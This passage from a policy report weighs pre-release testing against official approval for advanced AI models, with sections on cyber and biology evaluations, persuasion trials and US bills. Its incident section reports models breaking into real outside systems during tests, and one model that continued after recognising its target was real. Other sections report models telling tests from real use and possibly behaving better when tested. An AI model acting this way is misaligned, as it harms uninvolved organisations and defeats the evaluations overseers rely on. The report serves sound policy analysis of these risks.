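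However, the two tiers could miss models that are mediocre overall but dangerous in one respect, which Vanschoren wants the safety tests to catch. A mediocre model with unusually good knowledge of pathogens could pass the first tier, which has no biology test, and never reach the second. A short test for each of the Code of Practice's four named risks would close most of this gap.

The first tier also relies on some of the weakest tests. Vanschoren describes cybersecurity benchmarks as quite mature but says those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. He recommends public support for better benchmarks and a group of experts to update them, perhaps every six months.

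The proposal would classify models rather than require official approval for them. If a model did badly, its provider would face heavier duties but could still release it after fulfilling them.

### Has testing changed a release?

The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's tests showed could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April 2026 the company announced it would not make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it instead gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

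Anthropic made this choice voluntarily, and its system card says that the company's own safety policy did not require it. The tests may also have changed less than the announcement suggests, because Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company had never formally planned to offer this version to everyone. The tests influenced how Anthropic launched the model, but there is no evidence that they stopped a planned public release.

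Outside testers confirmed the danger. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

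These results could overstate or understate how well the model would do in real attacks. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-protected company would be harder to attack. But the model was still improving when it reached the institute's limit on computing power, so an attacker with more computing power might do better. The 30% success rate is also based on only ten attempts, which gives it a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 65%.

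Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Publicly recorded serious flaws at 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, so part of the increase may reflect more searching. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages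 there were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

Epoch AI's review also shows why it matters which version testers examine. An early version of Mythos Preview performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose launch had caused no cyber catastrophe. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better. An authority that had tested only the early version could have concluded there was no special reason for caution.

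### Why do results depend on the setting?

Biology tests on a computer and in a laboratory have given very different impressions of how much AI helps. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and solved problems on a computer, and access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a real laboratory on tasks that model the steps for producing a virus. The novices had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

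AI may still have helped participants in the trial. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, although chance could explain the difference. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures before failing. Written advice may not have been enough for manual work, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

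The trial was also too small for a firm conclusion, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual rate of 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Tarnholm planned to act if its model made novices 1.5 times as successful, and it set its risk tier at 2. The interval includes both figures, so with such a result the company could not tell whether its model was harmless, borderline or over the limit, even after a trial twice as long as its own 20-day round of tests.

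The models also date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate, because newer models, more experienced users and tools that automate laboratory work could all increase the effect.

Persuasion tests depend even more on the setting. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot service and gave people four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

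| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in support for a monthly payment of $1,500 | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% interval | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |
| Shift on a three-question scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |

The main obstacle was that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention.

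Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Passing remarks also seem to persuade much less than a sustained argument. If the covert chatbot affected only the 60% who saw a mention, their average shift was about 0.034 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

A developer that tests only open conversations would therefore probably overestimate what a covertly biased chatbot could do in ordinary use. But relying on the 1-point result could lead it to underestimate the danger of a chatbot that people ask directly how to vote. The study also covers only one issue, on which few Americans have strong views. Even a small shift can matter at scale, since 1 percentage point among the 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function would be about 1.6 million people, although the interval for the covert effect includes zero.

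### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

Advanced models can often tell a test from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test less convincing. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use for *EvalDetectBench*, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They scored each model by how reliably it rated tests as more test-like than real use, with 0.5 meaning guessing and 1 meaning perfect separation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones.

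These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it thinks about this unprompted or changes its behaviour as a result. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which strengthening or weakening models' internal signals of being in a test changed their safety-related behaviour. The size and direction of the change differed between models. In another study, adding or removing written remarks about being in a test had at most a small effect on models' answers.

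*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an independent evaluator declined to judge whether an advanced model was safe because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. A regulator can at least notice such remarks, but a model that recognises the test without mentioning it is harder to deal with.

Developers can make tests look more like ordinary work, for example by basing them on real conversations. Li and colleagues also recommend publishing a recognition score beside each safety result. If Tarnholm reported that its model behaved well in 99% of tests but could identify 95% of them as tests, the AI Office would have reason to ask for more realistic ones.

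### What can change after the tests?

A model can become more capable after release even if its developer never changes it. Users can give it access to new software, connect it to other models or let it work on a problem for longer. In the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, performance was still improving at the limit of the institute's budget, which shows how much it can depend on computing power alone.

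Further training can also weaken safeguards, even if the new material is harmless. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) reports one comparison in which such training raised the share of unsafe answers in Korean from 6.0% to 16.5%. The increase in English was only 1.8 percentage points and could have been due to chance, so a company that tested only in English might have missed the problem.

This loss is also difficult to measure. For another model in the same study, an automated checker found more unsafe answers in Korean after training, but it also flagged more answers to harmless questions. Two of the four human readers detected an increase in unsafe answers. The study calls the increase "likely but not established".

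Tarnholm must reassess its own major changes, but the AI Act's systemic-risk duties do not normally require a customer who makes a small adaptation to test the result. Tarnholm could reduce the danger by testing a few typical adaptations before release, though it could not test every possible one.

### What if testing itself causes harm?

In 2026, models from several companies broke into real systems during tests. OpenAI disclosed the most serious known case, the Hugging Face breach, on 21 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into the company's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as login details. Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing.

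Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, affecting three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing contractor had left the connection open.

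In the most serious case, the model obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The earliest incident happened in April, about three months before the review. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

In these incidents, the models mostly mistook real systems for part of a test, which is the opposite of the mistake that worries evaluators. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison, so they do not prove that newer models are safer.

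Such behaviour can also be too rare for a normal round of tests to reveal. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If the behaviour occurred at random at that rate, a developer that did 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of seeing it.

A check tied to release comes too late to prevent these incidents, because the harm happens during the testing that the check requires. One incident involved a research model that Anthropic did not plan to release, so the check would never have applied to it. Requiring more hacking tests before release could increase the danger if the test environments were not secure.

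The more direct remedy is to secure those environments before testing starts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly, paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI did so partly because of the Hugging Face breach and partly because internal tests suggested that an upcoming model might reach its "critical" level of hacking ability.

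Lawmakers could also require a check before a company first uses a model internally. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview. It reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. A review that short can catch obvious problems but leaves little time to look for rare ones.

Companies' own procedures do not always start this early. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out a process for systemic risks, including those that meet the AI Act's definition. It applies this process to models released outside the company, but only in some cases to models used internally. The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. It is also asking experts whether evaluators embedded in companies should have advance notice of new training methods, which could help them spot a danger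 before the first test.

### Which risks can tests limit?

Tests can set an upper limit on some risks. If testers make 1,000 independent attempts to obtain a forbidden image and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate for attempts of that kind is below about 0.3%. Even so, 10 million such attempts could produce up to about 30,000 successes, and the limit does not apply to methods the testers did not try.

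For some other risks, tests can only give a warning, and for the rest, the harm appears only once many people use the model. The table sorts examples of systemic risks by what tests before release can establish, and names in brackets the law each example falls under.

| What tests can do | Risk | What a developer can learn before release | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a limit | Sexual images of real people (DSA, and possibly the AI Act) | How often the tested requests get past the safeguards | Whether users will find other ways to ask |
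| Set a limit | Large cyberattacks with a model that lacks the necessary skills (AI Act) | That skilled testers fail even without safeguards | Whether new tools or further training will add the skills |
| Give a warning | Large cyberattacks with a highly skilled model (AI Act) | That the model can attack a poorly defended network | How it would do against active defenders |
| Give a warning | Biological weapons (AI Act) | That an advanced model has relevant knowledge | How much it would help a novice in a laboratory |
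| Give a warning | Loss of control (AI Act) | That the model sometimes ignores restrictions | Whether it behaves the same way outside tests, and how often |
| Give a warning | Manipulation of voters (both laws) | How persuasive the model is in one conversation | How often people will have such conversations |
| Little before wide use | Emotional dependence on a chatbot (DSA) | Whether some answers encourage dependence | How months of use affect different people |
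| Little before wide use | False claims that spread through a social network (both laws) | How often the model makes false claims | Which claims people will share |

A developer can test for some forms of bias before release, but others depend on how an employer uses the model, so discrimination belongs in more than one row.

Long trials with volunteers can provide some early evidence about the last two risks. The persuasion experiment did this for political views, but it took 12 weeks and thousands of paid participants. Even a trial of that size could not show what happens when millions of people use the same chatbot and share its answers.

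How a model is released can move a risk from one group to another. Tests can estimate how often Tarnholm's biology filter fails on the company's own servers, but that estimate no longer applies if Tarnholm later publishes the model for download.

Progress in AI can have the same effect. Two years before it tested Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute found that the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, so their lack of skill limited the danger. Developers of the most advanced models can no longer rely on that limit, so they have to show that their safeguards work.

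## Would requiring official approval work better?

Under the AI Act, the developer of an advanced model must show that its safeguards work, but no authority has to agree before the launch. Requiring official approval would help most when a mistake can't be undone, such as publishing a dangerous model for download, and least when officials lack good tests or the staff to run them.

### What would the US bills require?

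In early December 2026, three major bills on advanced AI were before the US Congress or in draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, find that all three share a basic structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations and the government could block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests the model? | What can stop a release? | Status |
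|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The lack of official approval | Announced on 3 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside companies | Failure to meet government safety standards, or a decision by the Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | A government decision to block the model | Proposed |

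The verification organisations would be private auditors. Only the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced, according to Targeted News Service, would require official approval for each advanced model. The difference between requiring approval and giving officials a power to block matters most when officials do nothing, because the developer can then launch the model unless it needs approval.

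Hashim and colleagues nevertheless consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Evaluators would test models both before companies used them internally and before release, and the regulator could limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The bill's one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies should "show they've done their homework" before wide use. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

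The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under its July version, an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk had to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model, even during development. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, objects that this version never required anyone to decide before launch whether to block a model. The DSA doesn't require that decision either.

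An earlier bill, California's SB 1047, would have required audited safeguards before release and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, although he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

### Where do governments already check models?

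The UK government's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test advanced models before release if the developer cooperates. The UK institute, which tested Claude Mythos Preview, cannot forbid a launch. Sexton points out that a company can withdraw from voluntary testing at any time.

President Trump expanded voluntary testing in an executive order of 2 June 2026. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, use secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models the voluntary framework covers, as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains. The order states that it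 does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which removed both models from public access. Sexton reports that another company had found a way around Fable's safeguards and alerted officials who had not been involved in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the controls without explaining why.

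On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to official approval without a law behind it. Two cases do not establish a general rule, and OpenAI formally agreed to the delay. But OpenAI had good reason to agree, because it had just seen the government take a rival's models offline.

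These events show that a government can delay a release quickly. They provide little evidence of whether it can do so fairly, because outsiders don't know what standard it applied. Five Democratic senators complained in August about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). The Center for American Progress warns that a president could favour companies in which his family had invested, or give one political party early access to a model. It proposes public disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress.

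China's rules are closer to official approval. Since August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public has had to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Formally this is only registration, but a company can hardly launch openly if the authorities withhold it. The rules also require content to reflect "core socialist values". An approval authority applies whatever standards the government gives it, so a broad instruction to protect "civic discourse" could let officials suppress lawful political speech in Europe too.

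### How far does the comparison with medicines go?

A company tests a new medicine in the laboratory and usually on animals, then needs permission to test it on people. In early trials, researchers look for harmful effects in a small group. In later trials they look for a suitable dose, and in the largest they usually compare the medicine with a placebo or an existing treatment. The regulator reviews the results and decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular illness and group of patients. Doctors and the company report side effects after approval, and the regulator can restrict or withdraw the medicine.

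The FDA is the US agency that approves medicines and medical devices. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that cites Carpenter and Ezell's paper "An FDA for AI", calls for "earnest consideration" of a similar system for advanced models, but lists preparations that a government should make first.

Three features of medicine approval would suit AI models: the company has to produce the evidence, the product reaches more people in stages, and monitoring continues after approval. Approval can also come with conditions. An authority could approve Tarnholm's model only for use on the company's own servers with its biology filter switched on, just as some medicines are approved only for sale on prescription.

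The main difference from medicines is that a general-purpose model has no stated use. A regulator can weigh an asthma drug's benefits against its risks for people with asthma, but it would be much harder to weigh all the uses of a model that writes software, tutors children and ranks job applicants. A medicine also mainly affects the person who takes it, whereas a cyberattack made with a model harms people who never chose to use the model. Finally, patients in a drug trial do not change their behaviour to make the drug look safe, but some models can recognise tests and might behave better during them.

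Approval therefore works better for AI products with a narrow purpose. *Certified Safe* notes that the FDA had already authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI. The recruitment tool built on Tarnholm's model would likewise be a better candidate for approval than the model itself.

The comparison also helps answer the objection that no developer can prove a model safe. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article, argues that nobody can yet say when testers have done enough, and concludes that the government should license private verifiers, who would have to develop the tests quickly. But medicine regulators do not demand proof that a drug is harmless either. The text of the July bill, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), similarly treats risk reduction as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic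 risk. Developers could meet that standard, though two officials could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

### How many safe models would an approval rule hold up?

Even an accurate test would stop many safe models if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous, and the authority's test catches 90% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The test would then stop 18 dangerous models and 49 safe ones.

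| | Flagged and held up | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Safe models | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged models are dangerous:

18 ÷ 67 ≈ 27%

Whether the rule is worth having depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to hold up a safe one. Suppose holding up one safe model does 1 unit of harm and releasing one dangerous model does M units. If the authority released everything, the total harm would be 20M. If it used the test, the total would be 2M + 49. If it set a stricter pass mark that caught 19 of the dangerous models but held up 196 safe ones, the total would be M + 196. If it held back every model until better tests existed, the total would be 980.

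| Rule | M = 1 | M = 10 | M = 300 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | **20** | 200 | 6,000 | 20,000 |
| Use the normal pass mark | 51 | **69** | 649 | 2,049 |
| Use the strict pass mark | 197 | 206 | **496** | 1,196 |
| Hold everything back | 980 | 980 | 980 | **980** |

The lowest figure in each column is in bold. The normal test becomes worthwhile once a miss is about 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm. The strict pass mark is better above 147 times, and holding everything back is better above 784 times.

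One rule is therefore unlikely to suit every risk. If a hosted chatbot sometimes gives rude answers, the developer can correct it within days, so M is low. If an open model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, helps people build biological weapons, M could be very large, because nobody can recall the copies. This is the best argument for requiring official approval of open models.

Requiring approval would also have drawbacks. Researchers and small firms rely on open models, and a long delay would leave them more dependent on the companies that sell access to hosted ones. An authority would need to compare an open model with what people can already download, because blocking one that adds no new danger would hurt researchers and small firms without making anyone safer.

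The example also depends on the authority knowing how accurate its test is. It would not know this for biological weapons, because a trial with 153 novices could not distinguish a harmless model from one over Tarnholm's limit. If models behaved well only because they recognised the test, the catch rate might fall to 50%. The authority would then approve 10 dangerous models while still holding up 49 safe ones. Official approval could increase the harm if it made customers less careful. Sexton, who supports mandatory vetting, accepts that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact".

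### Could an authority do the job?

Developers release advanced models every few months, but Sexton notes that the FDA can take years to decide. In June 2026, for example, the agency approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years. A delay that long would make an AI model obsolete before launch. It could also reduce safety by making the people who need to fix software flaws wait for a model that finds them.

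A deadline for the decision would limit the delay, but lawmakers would have to choose what happens if the authority misses it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI must evaluate a model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may launch if CAISI misses the deadline. It concludes that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. If a missed deadline blocked the launch instead, an underfunded authority would keep safe models off the market.

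CAISI has a budget of $15 million, which Sexton considers far too small. If it spent all of this on examining 30 major releases a year, it would have $500,000 for each. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year, which would allow about $3.3 million per release. The AI Office's small safety unit would face a similar problem. Governments could charge developers a fee for each application, as medicine regulators do, but the authority would then depend partly on the industry for its income.

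Money would not solve the problem if the authority lacked independence. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* (2026) points out that, under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary could appoint the head of the new regulator without Senate confirmation. That official would have great influence over the AI industry but little protection from political pressure.

Private auditors could add staff and some distance from politicians. But the companies they check would pay them, and Sexton warns that they could become rubber stamps. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July bill tried to limit this risk by requiring Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the auditors were still independent. The DSA's audits raise the same concern.

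### Would approval favour the largest companies?

An approval process costs a small developer a larger share of its turnover. If the evidence for one application costs €2 million, that is 0.1% of an annual turnover of €2 billion, but 20% of one of €10 million. Large companies can also hire former officials and offer to help write the rules.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a possible example of such influence. In October, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers. Hashim argues that the draft was much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and might have made it even harder, legally, to stop a dangerous release. A company's proposal shows why developers should not write the standards they must meet, although it is not evidence that the company has captured a regulator. Americans for Responsible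 Innovation (2026) and other groups made that demand in a September letter to the Senate, asking that the government set binding standards and require independent audits.

A high computing threshold would exempt most small developers from an approval requirement. The July FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). That is ten times the AI Act's threshold for presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities, and few small companies could afford that much computing power.

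### Would developers move abroad?

An EU approval rule could apply to every company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Tarnholm would still have to comply if it moved its offices to California. It could avoid the rule only by giving up its EU customers, though it could postpone compliance by launching elsewhere first. For hosted models, the main drawback would then be that Europeans got new products later.

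The rule would be much weaker for open models. If Tarnholm published its weights from California and blocked downloads from the EU, someone in Paris could still get a copy through a server in another country. So open releases, for which approval is most valuable, are also the hardest for one government to control.

An American rule would reach further, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all subject to US law. It would still not cover open models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Two authorities could share test results to save time, but each would have to protect the developer's secrets and might weigh the risks differently.

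### What about models that nobody releases?

Approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing. The SAFE AI Act draft would require an earlier check, before internal use. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies also want models examined before both internal and external deployment. For Tarnholm, an earlier check would move the deadline from 6 September to the day in May when its engineers start using a coding agent built on the model. That check would still come after training and some testing.

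Another bill, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to shut down their AI systems. Lieu's office cites the Hugging Face breach as a reason in *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*. A shutdown would limit the damage from a hosted model if somebody noticed the problem, but it would not limit the damage from downloaded copies.

### Which middle options could work?

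Lawmakers could go further than the DSA without requiring official approval for every advanced model. The table shows how four options would apply to Tarnholm, which finishes its assessment on 1 September 2027 and plans to launch five days later.

| Option | What would change for Tarnholm? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A standstill of 20 business days after it files a full report | The launch moves to 30 September | If officials do not object in time, the model launches |
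| Staged release | Verified laboratories get the model in September and the public gets it in December | A small group may not reveal how the public will use it |
| Mandatory outside evaluation | Little, because it already uses outside evaluators under the Code | The evaluators cannot stop the launch |
| Official approval above 10^26 operations | Nothing, because it used 3 × 10^25 | Smaller models can also be dangerous |

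A standstill would fill the clearest gap in EU law. The Commission already has some power to stop a launch in an emergency if it sees signs of a breach, but it may receive the full evidence too late to use that power. With a standstill of 20 business days, the AI Office could read Tarnholm's complete Model Report, ask about the failed biology test in June and repeat the most important test.

A similar rule under the DSA would have made TikTok Lite an easier case. If the waiting period began only when the Commission received a complete ad hoc risk assessment, TikTok could not lawfully have launched its rewards programme without one. The rule would have helped less with Grok if X had decided that the image feature was unlikely to have a critical impact. It would therefore need to list changes that always require an assessment. It would also need to exempt urgent fixes.

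Staged release gives officials evidence that laboratory tests cannot provide. Sexton recommends giving defenders of critical infrastructure access first, much as Anthropic did voluntarily with Mythos Preview. If they find a serious flaw, the developer can fix it before millions of people have access. But vetted partners don't represent the public well. A hospital's security team, for example, is unlikely to ask for fake nude pictures of a classmate or confide in a chatbot for months.

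A US bill from 2025 is a precedent for mandatory outside evaluation. It would have banned developers from deploying models trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they joined a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers would have had to hand over their code, training data and weights on request. The bill's stated purpose was to give Congress evidence for later rules (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). Testing first is sensible because an authority can learn how often its tests are wrong before it has the power to refuse approval.

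Six American companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have promised the White House something weaker than official approval. They agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for controlling their models a month later. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The pledges are voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract in December, yet release a new model before the auditor had examined it.

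Requiring official approval only above a capability threshold would let the authority concentrate its scarce staff on the models most likely to be dangerous. Suppose all 20 dangerous models in the earlier example are among the 100 most capable, and the authority tests only those. It still catches 18 but holds up only 4 safe models instead of 49, so about 82% of the flagged models are dangerous. But if 10 of the dangerous models fall below the threshold, the authority catches only 9 and misses 11.

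The choice of threshold therefore matters as much as the test. A threshold based on training compute would miss a dangerous small model distilled from a larger one. The US executive order uses tests of hacking ability, which measure one danger more directly but don't cover others, such as help with biological weapons. An authority could combine the two approaches by automatically including every model above a compute threshold, then adding any smaller model that does too well on a short test for each major danger.
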